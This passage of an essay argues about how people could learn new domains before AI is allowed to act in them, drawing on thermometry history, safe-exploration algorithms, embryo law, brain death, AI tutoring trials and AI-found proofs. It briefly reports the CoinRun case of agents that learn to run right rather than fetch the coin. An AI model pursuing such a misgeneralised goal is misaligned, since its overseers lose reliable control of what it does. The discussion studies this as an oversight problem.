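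There is no statistical way to determine what level of kappa is high enough. In 1977 the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch labelled values above 0.8 "almost perfect", and researchers still use their labels, though both acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. A regulator should require a higher kappa where a wrong answer would do more harm. She should also check which patients the groups got wrong, because seven disagreements about the same kind of machine are more worrying than seven scattered at random.

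### How people overrate their understanding

People tend to overestimate how well they understand the way things work, so it would be unwise to rely on asking the doctors whether they understood the course, even though this would take much less effort. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this tendency in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they had people rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. People then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the mechanisms. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

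One likely reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that English encourages this confusion. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. A doctor who has learned to adjust brain machines could easily believe she knows what they do.

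AI may make the problem worse. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that scientists who trust AI as a partner may come to believe they understand more than they do. They add that scientists may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI tools are good at testing. They present this as a risk and don't measure how often it happens. Similarly, a group of doctors might do well on every new case their AI proposes and never see the kind they would get wrong. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* raises a similar concern, because people tend to feel they know whatever they can easily look up or get from an AI.

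According to the same essay, part of the well-known finding that the least competent people overrate themselves most is regression to the mean. People who score very badly were often unlucky as well as ignorant, so they would do somewhat better on a second test without learning anything. If the organisers reteach only the groups that agreed least, some of their later improvement will come from this effect. A comparison group that takes the second test without the course would show how much.

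Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends two tools that would suit the checks. Scientists can preregister a study, which means publishing their predictions and methods before they collect the data, and they can write their theory as a formal model. Both make it harder for them to decide afterwards that they had expected the result. The Leeds and Osaka doctors should likewise write down their predictions about the fish before anyone serves the meal.

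Physics teachers have worked on this problem for decades. In 1992 David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of the basic ideas in Newton's mechanics. It needs almost no calculation, and its wrong answers are beliefs that students hold. In one question, a heavy lorry hits a small car. Many students who can recite Newton's third law and use it in calculations answer that the lorry exerts the greater force, though the two forces are equal. When the Harvard physicist Eric Mazur gave his own class a test of this kind, one student asked whether to answer the way Mazur had taught or the way the student actually thought about these things.

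Richard Hake collected results for 6,542 students in 62 courses in 1998. He divided each class's improvement by the most it could have improved:

gain = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before).

In traditional lecture courses the average gain was 0.23, so a class that began at 40 per cent would finish at about 54 per cent, even though most of its students passed. In courses where students discussed problems and got immediate feedback, the average was 0.48. Clear explanation isn't enough. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that people who have just watched something being explained are particularly prone to overestimate how well they understand it. An AI that explains well could have this effect on almost everyone it teaches.

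A concept inventory for brain machines would be harder to write. Hestenes and his colleagues knew the right answers, and they had interviewed enough students to know the common wrong ones. In a new domain, the wrong answers would have to come from the first learners, so their teachers should record early mistakes carefully. For some questions, nobody would have a right answer until the groups had been through the other checks.

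### How hot is a kiln?

The history of temperature, which the philosopher Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), shows roughly what it took to extend an everyday question into a new domain. In the eighteenth century, people could answer "how hot is it?" in any room or bath by using a mercury thermometer. But mercury boils at about 675 degrees Fahrenheit, and a potter's kiln gets far hotter. The English potter Josiah Wedgwood had to rely on terms such as "red heat" and "white heat", which he called "indeterminate expressions", according to Chemistry World's *Taming the fiery heat of kiln and furnace*.

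Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks when it is fired and stays shrunk after it cools. According to the Royal Society's *Degrees Wedgwood* (2023), he moulded small pieces of clay to fit the wide end of a tapering brass gauge. After firing, a piece slid further along before it stuck, and he read the heat from a scale engraved on the side. This gave potters a numerical measure of heat in 1782, but no way to convert the new degrees to the old. He tried to link the two scales using a piece of silver, whose expansion he could compare with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones. He concluded that one of his degrees equalled 130 of Fahrenheit's.

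NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature* reproduce Chang's comparison of his results with those of other early methods and with modern values:

| Melting point of | Wedgwood's clay (his degrees) | His conversion (°F) | Other early methods (°F) | Modern value (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 28 | 4,717 | 1,000 to 2,233 | about 1,763 |
| Copper | 27 | 4,587 | 1,450 to 2,548 | about 1,984 |
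| Gold | 32 | 5,237 | 1,301 to 2,590 | about 1,948 |
| Cast iron | 130 | 17,977 | 1,601 to 3,479 | 2,100 to 2,190 |

Wedgwood's clay measurements implied that cast iron melts at a temperature well above that of the sun's surface, and that silver melts at a higher temperature than copper, when it melts at a lower one. A later conversion roughly halved the size of his degree. This reduced his figure for silver to 1,893 degrees Fahrenheit but left cast iron at 8,696, which is still far too high, so the conversion to Fahrenheit can't have been the only problem. Clay probably doesn't shrink evenly as it gets hotter.

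Wedgwood's critics had no perfect thermometer to compare with his. One measured how far a platinum rod expanded and assumed that it expanded evenly. Others dropped a hot object into ice or water and assumed that its heat capacity stayed constant, or timed how long it took to cool and assumed a law of cooling. Chang thinks each of these standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's: "Their main strength was in their agreement with each other." The agreement was rough, and the table shows estimates for gold more than a thousand degrees apart. But the methods relied on different assumptions, so it would have been a strange coincidence if they had all erred in the same direction and only the clay was right.

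Investigators got much closer agreement at the cold end of the scale. In Siberia in the 1730s or early 1740s, Johann Gmelin recorded −120 degrees Fahrenheit because the mercury in his thermometer had frozen and shrunk. A century later, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer and a thermocouple, which turns heat into electric current, and got about −40.5 degrees Celsius. Six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied how he built them. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5 degrees Celsius at high temperatures, while air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees. This gave Regnault a good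 reason to prefer air thermometers, though it didn't prove that they were correct.

Chang draws two requirements from this history that closely match the checks. Where an old measure and a new one both apply, they should agree, just as clear cases should keep their answers. And if the word already has some meaning in the new domain, the new measure should fit that meaning. "Hot" had a meaning in the kiln, since potters knew that more fuel made it hotter and that some metals melted before others. The physicist Percy Bridgman would have disagreed, since he held in 1927 that a concept is nothing more than the operations used to measure it, so a new way of measuring gives a new concept. On his view, Wedgwood couldn't have been wrong about Fahrenheit degrees in a kiln, because the Fahrenheit scale didn't extend to kiln temperatures. Chang replies that people looked for a measure because they already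 sensed that the same property continued at those temperatures.

This is encouraging for staged learning. People turned a question with only rough answers into one with exact answers, without a perfect starting point. But it took them about half a century, and temperature is an easy case because, as far as anyone can now tell, all the methods could converge on one property. If Leeds measures whether a patient's decisions are her own by what she approves of later, and Osaka by where the decisions began, better instruments may only make it clearer that they are measuring two things.

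Another difficulty is that potters fired their kilns before anyone could measure how hot they were. Wedgwood's notebooks record more than 5,000 experiments, and he could hardly have learned about kiln heat without firing kilns.

### Expanding a safe set

Engineers who tune robots have a precise rule for trying new settings when a bad one could cause damage. SafeOpt, an algorithm by Yanan Sui and colleagues, starts with a few settings that people know to be safe and works outwards. *A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design* (2023) sets out its steps. A new setting x′ counts as safe if some setting x in the current safe set satisfies

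l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Here l(x) is a cautious estimate of how safe x is, the lower end of a confidence interval. The distance between the settings is d(x, x′), L is the fastest that safety can change per unit of distance, and h is the lowest acceptable level of safety. The algorithm then tests a setting in the safe set, either because it might be the best one or because testing it might let the set grow. Each result narrows the confidence intervals, and the algorithm applies the rule again.

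Suppose a regulator uses this rule for brain machines and measures distance by the percentage of neurons replaced. Patients must score at least 80 on a memory test. Each extra per cent replaced can lower the score by at most 5 points. With 2 per cent replaced, patients score at least 90, so the rule permits up to 4 per cent, because 90 − 5 × 2 = 80. Doctors try 4 per cent and cautiously estimate that patients still score at least 88, so they may go on to 5.6 per cent. If that estimate had been exactly 80, they would have had to stop at 4 per cent.

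The guarantee depends on the value of L. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) makes it a central assumption that the user knows this number, along with a distance and a first set of safe settings. If the regulator sets L too low, she will approve something dangerous. If she sets it very high to be safe, the permitted steps shrink almost to nothing. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) finds that the worst-case value one could justify in advance is typically so large that it prevents expansion. It also criticises SafeOpt for expanding in every direction, including some already known to be worse. A regulator can avoid this by leaving a domain closed if nobody wants anything from it.

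A greater difficulty is how to measure distance. The percentage of neurons replaced can mislead, because 1 per cent of a brain is hundreds of millions of cells, more than enough to include those that control breathing. The mirror-imaged dog is close to an ordinary one in geometry but very different in what it can eat. For concepts, nobody has a measure of how far "alive" must stretch to cover a new kind of patient, and the rule depends on having one. SafeOpt also assumes that every setting has a safety level, whether or not anyone has measured it, which may be false in the domains staged learning is for.

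An AI may not notice when it has gone too far from familiar cases and should ask for help. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reports an experiment in CoinRun, the video game in which agents learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. The agent could hand control to a mentor when it seemed to be in an unfamiliar situation. Several sophisticated novelty detectors did no better than asking for help at random. The two best methods were simpler. In one, the agent asked whenever no move seemed clearly right. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so it was more likely to have asked for help the longer a level went on. That second method worked partly because running to the wrong wall does no harm in CoinRun. Plaut suspects the detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those they were designed for. The change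 might be even harder to detect when a machine produces the right brain signal for the wrong reason.

People may have to use a cruder approach, listing the features that have always gone together in the cases they understand and opening only cases that separate one of them at a time. They would first open the case of a patient whose machines replace damaged cells but leave her memory, conversation and decisions unchanged, and later that of a patient whose machines also store new memories. Each step would need its own round of checks. When a question stops having an answer, people would know which change was responsible. But the number of features lost doesn't truly measure how far a case is from the ones people understand, because losing one feature may matter more than losing five others.

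### Learning only by acting

The kilns raise a problem for any plan to learn first and act later. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time they see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Early in the twentieth century, for example, a British royal commission on motor cars worried a good deal about the dust that cars threw up from unsurfaced roads. Experts could have studied cars for years without foreseeing suburbs, and by the time suburbs existed, people there depended too much on cars to give them up easily.

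Keeping AI out of a domain until people understand it avoids the expensive side of the dilemma, but people may still be unable to learn enough beforehand. They will learn some of what they need to know about brain machines only once a patient has them. So if no AI may act until people have learned everything they need, they may never finish learning.

Collingridge's own answer was to favour decisions that people can quickly recognise as mistaken and easily reverse. For staged learning, that means including small trials before the domain opens. Doctors could begin with machines that run alongside living neurons and can be switched off. They would fix the number of patients and the end date in advance, and write down what they expect and what would make them stop. They should also switch some machines off early, to check that the change can be reversed.

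Trials of this kind would teach people a lot, but they can't remove the dilemma. Testing a machine beside a living neuron doesn't show what happens when the neuron is gone. A trial with ten patients won't show what happens to a society when half its voters have machines in their heads. And a patient may not want to go back, or may have changed so much that it is unclear whose wishes the doctors should follow. Where the only informative trial is irreversible, people must either take a risk they don't understand or leave the domain closed.

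### The fourteen-day limit

The law on human embryo research is probably the best real example of people opening a domain up to a limit and then arguing about moving that limit. In 1984, a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should keep embryos in the laboratory for no more than fourteen days. At about that point, before the nervous system begins to form, a faint band called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo can no longer split into twins. Parliament made the limit law in 1990. As a history from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics explains, the term "primitive streak" is potentially ambiguous, so the law declares that the streak has appeared by the end of day fourteen at the latest. Legislators thus replaced a question that might lack a clear answer with one that, because "everyone can count to 14", as Warnock remarked, anybody could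 answer from a calendar.

The limit lasted for decades and spread to many countries, but for most of that time it hardly restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive for that long. In 2016 two teams came close to the limit and stopped. In 2021 the international society of stem-cell researchers dropped the limit from its guidelines and recommended reviewing longer experiments case by case, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Limit on lab-grown human embryos dropped by stem-cell body*. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended that British law allow up to 30 days. Each project going beyond 14 days would have to justify its own time limit, which the regulator would enforce.

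In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, objects that the rule hardly restricted scientists when they couldn't reach its limit, and that they began asking for an extension once they could. She adds that the public heard about the benefits from people who stand to gain from the research. Norah Fogarty of King's College London replies in effect that the council was right to treat the matter as an ethical question for society and to consult the public, including through a citizens' summit of 110 people. Both have a point. Public deliberation is a proper way to make the choice, but the pressure to extend the limit came from a new ability as well as from new understanding. The same is likely to happen with AI, because a closed domain is easy to keep closed until an AI can do something valuable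 there.

### Embryo models without a day zero

Scientists can now also use stem cells to grow structures that resemble early embryos. These embryo models don't come from an egg and a sperm, and Sawai, Ishida and colleagues (2026) point out in *What counts as an embryo?* that the models have no "day 0". They can skip stages of development and don't necessarily grow at a steady pace. Fertilisation, age and stage of development had always gone together, but in these models they don't, so the once-convenient question "is it more than fourteen days old?" may have no useful answer.

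Whether the law covers a model depends on wording that legislators chose before anyone had thought of such models. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, cites a complaint that this makes the outcome haphazard. Spanish and German statutes mention fertilisation, so the models fall outside them. Australia's statute also covers other processes that start organised development, so it can apply to them. It is still unclear whether Singapore's law applies.

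Australia came closest to staged learning. When researchers reported in June 2020 that they had made embryo-like structures from reprogrammed adult cells, the authorities halted further experiments while a licensing committee worked out what the structures were. *Three-Dimensional Models of Implantation Using Human Stem Cells* records that the committee classed them as embryos and issued the first licence in October 2022, for at most 117,010 of them. In 2023 the committee considered a different model, which has the three basic layers of the body but lacks some of the tissues that would form a placenta. The NHMRC, the committee's parent council, explains that this model didn't count as an embryo because it couldn't develop all the parts of a normal one. The committee also interprets "14 days" as a stage of development rather than a date. It warns that each ruling covers only the model examined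 and the science at the time.

The Australians halted the work, sorted the cases, allowed one kind with a cap on numbers, and kept the right to review that decision. But they spent most of the two-year halt interpreting a statute. Much of the committee's work was deciding whether a structure with most of an embryo's parts should get an embryo's protection, which more biology couldn't have settled.

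New concepts can also go out of date quickly. From 2021 the stem-cell society (ISSCR) divided embryo models into "integrated" ones, which include the supporting tissues an embryo needs to develop further, and "non-integrated" ones, which don't. Only the integrated kind needed full review. The society retired both terms in 2025. Moris, Martinez Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models*, explain that researchers had come to doubt that a model needs those supporting tissues to develop features that matter morally. The distinction lasted four years, even though specialists had drawn it with care. People who open a domain to AI should expect some of their new concepts to fail about as fast, and should know in advance which permissions depend on which concept.

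Moris and colleagues propose that reviewers consider several features together: the stage a model has reached, how far its organs work as one system, whether it could develop into a fetus, whether it could form working neural circuits, and what troubles the public. Researchers would name the stretch of development they want to study, the point where they will stop, and how and how often they will check whether they have reached it. They would need a new review to go further. Because nobody knows exactly what pain or consciousness requires, experiments should normally stop well short of both. Japan adopted something similar in April 2026. Its guidelines set no common time limit, but researchers must define the shortest period that serves their purpose and justify it to an ethics committee.

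Holm (2025), in *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research*, doubts that such rules can soundly rest on either of the obvious foundations, embryo law or what the models could become. Embryo law is a political compromise from another time, and nobody knows what the models could become because ethical rules prevent scientists from putting a human model in a womb to find out. This is another instance of Collingridge's dilemma, and here almost everyone agrees not to run the trial. Requiring researchers to name stopping points in advance doesn't answer Holm's objection, but it limits how much can go wrong before someone reviews the work again.

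### Opening by patient count

A regulator could also widen an AI's permissions based only on how many patients it has treated. Suppose she lets an AI prescribe acne creams to people who haven't seen a doctor. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks only a sample. Oversight loosens without anyone having to show that they understand anything new.

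That seems reasonable for acne. Doctors know what a rash is and what a bad reaction to a cream looks like, so every patient adds evidence about a question that already has an answer. Even so, if none of the first 500 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 in 1,000. The regulator would learn much less from a count for brain machines. Five hundred contented patients might be listed as successes before anyone had worked out whether "success" should include a patient whose machine now makes her decisions for her.

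## How fast people learn compared with how fast AI moves

Australia's embryo committee took about two years to rule on a single kind of embryo model. If AI becomes able to work in a new domain every month, checks that careful could keep most domains closed for a very long time. The wait depends on what people have to do. A student may need only an hour to learn some physics that her teachers already understand, but a society may need decades to settle what an old word means in a new situation.

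### Redefining death

For most of history, a person who stopped breathing soon lost her heartbeat, and a person whose brain stopped working soon lost both. Doctors could use any of these signs to recognise death, and nobody had to say which mattered most. Then ventilators made it possible to keep air moving through a patient's lungs, and so keep her heart beating, after her brain had permanently stopped working. Doctors could examine such a patient thoroughly and still not know whether to call her dead.

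Machines could keep patients breathing long before doctors had an answer to whether someone with no detectable brain activity was dead. A hospital in Boston first used Philip Drinker's iron lung in 1928. During Copenhagen's polio epidemic of 1952, medical students squeezed air into patients' lungs by hand, and mechanical ventilators spread through hospitals soon afterwards. By 1959 the French doctors Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon had seen 23 patients in a condition they called *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma. The patients did not breathe unaided and had no detectable brain activity, but Mollaret and Goulon did not call them dead.

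In August 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School took that step in its report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*. It proposed that doctors declare a patient dead if she does not respond to anything, does not move or breathe unaided, and has no reflexes. A flat recording of her brain waves would help confirm this. Doctors were to rule out drugs and extreme cold, and to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later. The committee wanted a new definition because patients with no hope of recovery were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and because the old criteria could cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants. Christiaan Barnard had carried out the first human heart transplant only eight months earlier.

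Kansas wrote the idea into law in 1970. In 1981 a presidential commission recommended a model law for all the American states, and most of them adopted it, some with changes. Under this law a person is dead if her circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if all functions of her entire brain have. So it took 16 years to go from the Copenhagen epidemic to the Harvard report, and another 13 to reach the model law.

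Even that did not settle the question. British doctors diagnose death from the loss of the brain stem alone, whereas American law requires the loss of the whole brain. Japan accepted brain death only in 1997, and at first only for people who had agreed to donate their organs. Some patients who pass the American tests still release hormones that control the body's water balance, so not all of their brain functions have stopped. In December 2013 doctors in California declared a thirteen-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets people reject brain death on religious grounds. She stayed on a ventilator there until 2018, legally alive in New Jersey but dead in California. The commission that drafts model laws for the states tried to revise the 1981 text, but paused in 2023 because its members could not agree.

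Doctors spent some of this time learning whether anyone who met the criteria ever recovered, a question that has an answer. But they spent much of it choosing which of several things to count as death, and more knowledge of neurology could not have settled that choice. People who plan to learn a domain before opening it to AI should expect both kinds of work, and the choosing may take longer.

The history also poses a problem for staged learning. If hospitals had refused to switch on a ventilator until everyone agreed what death was, many polio patients who went on to recover would have suffocated. A defender of staged learning could reply that people had early warnings. In 1902 the surgeon Harvey Cushing described a patient with a brain tumour whose heart beat for 23 hours under artificial respiration after his own breathing had failed. People could have started debating what death was then,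 half a century before the question became urgent. That seems right, but it is a better argument for starting to learn early than for keeping the machines switched off.

### Trials of AI teaching

Individuals can learn far faster than this when somebody already knows the answers. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 194 students on a Harvard physics course. For one lesson, half the students worked at home with an AI tutor while the others attended a class built around solving problems in groups. The halves swapped for the next lesson. The median test score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the tutoring, so the gain was more than twice as large with the tutor. The typical student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 in class.

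The students took the tests without the tutor's help, so they had learned something. But they took them immediately after the lesson, so the tests didn't measure how much they remembered a month later. The researchers had also given the tutor worked solutions to every problem, which nobody could do for a domain that only an AI understands.

A larger trial shows why it matters to test people without the help they had while learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. While practising mathematics, some pupils could use an ordinary chatbot, some could use a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, and the rest had only their books and notes. On the practice problems, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and pupils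 with the hints scored 127 per cent higher. Then everyone took an exam without AI. The pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI, and did not notice that they had learned less. The pupils who had used the hints did about as well as those who had never had AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

Adults at work can make the same mistake. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. They finished the tasks about two minutes faster, a difference small enough to be chance. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who had it write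 the code. But people chose how to use it, so the keener learners may have asked more questions.

Both the pupils in Turkey and the programmers learned more when AI gave them hints or explanations than when it did the work for them. An AI tutor can therefore help people learn known material faster, as it did at Harvard, if it makes them do the thinking. Examiners should test the doctors in Leeds and Osaka with their AI assistants switched off. Otherwise they may measure how well the doctors and assistants do together, which could improve while the doctors themselves get worse.

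### Mathematics in 2026

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed, in 1859. Mathematical cases like this show how long people take to digest an answer that AI has found. They can't show how long a question takes to acquire an answer, as the history of death can, because the hypothesis was already true in 1859, whether or not anyone ever proved it.

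The proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that no paper came with it because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all four of his machine checks had finished without errors by the next day. Four days after that, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed Rubinstein's checks on 26 November. A mathematician reading 500 lines a day would need about 93 years for the original and about five months for the shorter version.

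A person could read the lines without understanding the proof. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, and by 22 November it ran to 265 pages. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates that rest on published theorems. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. The computer has checked all of this, but people don't yet have an account they can follow from beginning to end. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

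In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow illustrates the difference between checking a proof and understanding it. As a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a difficult manuscript, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked instead for the intuition behind the proof, which Fortnow couldn't give. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

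People sometimes digest an AI's result almost at once. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that take each point of a space to another point using polynomials, which are formulas built by adding and multiplying. It held that if such a map never folds or crushes the space around any point, it never sends two different points to the same place. An example found with Claude refuted it in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, date the announcement to 20 July 2026. The example consists of three formulas, and anyone can check by hand that they send (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0).

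The formulas alone give no idea why this works. One day after the announcement, Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. For the example to succeed, 1,329 separate coefficients had to cancel out, which in his view made it look like a miracle. His explanation, which builds on one that others had already given, starts from something a schoolchild could follow. Take the cubic polynomial (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). It can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways:

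- (x − 1) times (x² − 5x + 6)
- (x − 2) times (x² − 4x + 3)
- (x − 3) times (x² − 3x + 2)

Multiplying the two factors gives the same cubic for three different pairs. But if the cubic changes very slightly, each root moves only a little, and it stays clear which root belonged to the linear factor. So no two pairs that are close together give the same cubic, although three separate pairs do. The conjecture ruled out this behaviour. The remaining step is to show that three ordinary coordinates can describe a suitable set of such pairs. Tao verifies this by calculation, and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

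People can also disagree about how much an explanation has explained. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, accounts for which terms appear in the formulas but treats their coefficients as an open problem. Tao's construction produces the coefficients, up to a simple change of variables. Someone who wants to know why it is these coefficients and no others may still feel that the derivation doesn't explain it.

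OpenAI submitted a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined piece of mathematics. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians examined it. The committee's second statement, from early November, describes comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the ones physicists and mathematicians normally use. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that by 25 November the committee had found that OpenAI's formal statement was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it described was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. A computer could check whether the proof was valid, but only people who already understood the concept could check whether the theorem was about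 Yang–Mills theory, and no such committee could be assembled in a domain where nobody has the concept yet.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is perhaps the most encouraging case. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three of them. It held that there is a fixed number c, greater than zero, such that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm whose exponent grows like

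n log log n / √(log n),

which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow could already point readers of *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) to simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, who had given up some of the algorithm's speed to make the argument easier to follow. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation again. O'Donnell and Kintali may have had help from AI themselves, but either way people now had something they could read.

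They also learned things that OpenAI's paper had left out. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that a problem must have at least 2^131071 variables and clauses before the algorithm does anything cleverer than trying every possibility. That is far more than any computer could store. The hypothesis is false, but this algorithm won't make anyone's software faster. Researchers had also used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. As Fortnow points out, those conclusions have lost their support but may still be true, and somebody will have to re-examine them.

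Such successes are easier to find for famous results, because many talented people want to read them. OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once on 6 October, and most of them will attract far fewer readers. An online repository labels Anthropic's own refutation of the same hypothesis, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), "Human understanding: some parts". *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations informed by more than 600 replies from mathematicians, describes the older norm that a paper's authors should understand its argument and take responsibility for it.

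The delay may matter less when a question already has an answer and people have a trustworthy way to check it, because they may not need to learn the domain before they use the result. An engineer can rely on a theorem she does not understand, as long as it means what she thinks it means. But people who have not learned the domain will get less out of the result. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find some.

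Mathematicians fell behind within weeks, even though they had advantages that doctors studying rebuilt brains would lack. They had a nearly perfect checker, expert readers eager to start, and questions with clear meanings.

### A growing backlog

Suppose AI becomes able to enter 12 new domains a year, and people can master 4. The backlog of domains that AI could enter but people haven't yet mastered grows by 8 a year, reaching 40 after five years. If better teaching lets people master 8 a year, the backlog grows by 4 a year and reaches 20 after five years.

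| Domains people master each year | Waiting after five years | Further wait for the last domain in the queue | Waiting after five years if AI's pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 10 years | 352 |
| 8 | 20 | 2.5 years | 332 |

Doubling the rate of learning cuts the wait for the last domain to a quarter, because the queue is half as long and moves twice as fast. But it would hardly matter if the number of new domains AI could enter doubled each year, as in the last column. Starting with 12 in the first year, AI would be ready for 372 after five years. Companies that could make money in hundreds of closed domains would also press hard to have them opened.

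Doubling the rate of learning is harder than the Harvard trial might suggest, because instruction is only part of the work. Suppose a domain takes three months of teaching and nine months of experiments, comparisons between groups and arguments over doubtful cases. A tutor that teaches twice as fast would cut the total from twelve months to ten and a half. People would then master about 4.6 domains a year instead of 4, and 37 domains would still be waiting after five years. To do much better, people would have to speed up the experiments and the arguments as well. AI can help with the experiments, but it is less clear that people should want to settle questions such as when a person is dead more quickly.

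All these figures are invented, and the model is crude in at least one important way, because it treats domains as equal units. Learning one domain can make the next much easier. A doctor who has learned why handedness matters for food doesn't have to start again when she meets a mirror-imaged drug. If learning carries over like this, people's pace could rise over time too, though it might still not rise as fast as AI's, given Christiano and colleagues' worry that training can outpace science.

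### Who has to learn

The calculation treats humanity as a single student, but different people can study different domains at the same time, and that could be enough. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but that his word "elm" still referred to elms because he meant by it what people who could tell the trees apart meant. He called this the division of linguistic labour. If he is right, a question about a new domain might have an answer for everybody once a few specialists have learned enough.

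Specialists already depend on one another in this way. Fortnow says he gave up on fully understanding some of the most important proofs in his own field, even after seeing their authors give talks about them. He trusted the authors, and others who he hoped had read the papers. This is fine as long as the trust ultimately rests on somebody who has done the work of understanding. If it rests on an AI, no person can notice when the AI has drawn a distinction in the wrong place.

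Putnam's arrangement also works only if ordinary speakers accept the specialists' authority. Few people mind letting botanists decide what counts as an elm, but Jahi McMath's parents did mind letting neurologists decide what counted as dead, and it's hard to say that they had misunderstood the word. The neurologists knew much more than her parents about what had happened in her brain, but they had no special knowledge of whether a family should treat a warm, breathing body as a dead child. The Harvard committee consisted mostly of doctors and was open about its concern for the supply of organs. That concern was reasonable, but it was also a reason to let other people have a say.

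How much a person has to learn depends on what she will have to decide. Surgeons who put in brain implants need to know the domain thoroughly. A patient needs to understand how the implant may change her and which questions about those changes have no answer yet. A voter needs to understand the choice that the facts don't settle, which is often much simpler than the facts themselves. Few voters could read a recording of brain waves, but most could follow an argument about whether a person is dead when her brain has stopped working while her heart still beats.

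Specialists have to learn the domain too, though. A young surgeon who lets an AI assistant do her work may, like the programmers who let AI write their code, finish her training without the knowledge that others rely on her to have. A country could then have many qualified specialists but very few people who understand the domain.

### Which domains come first

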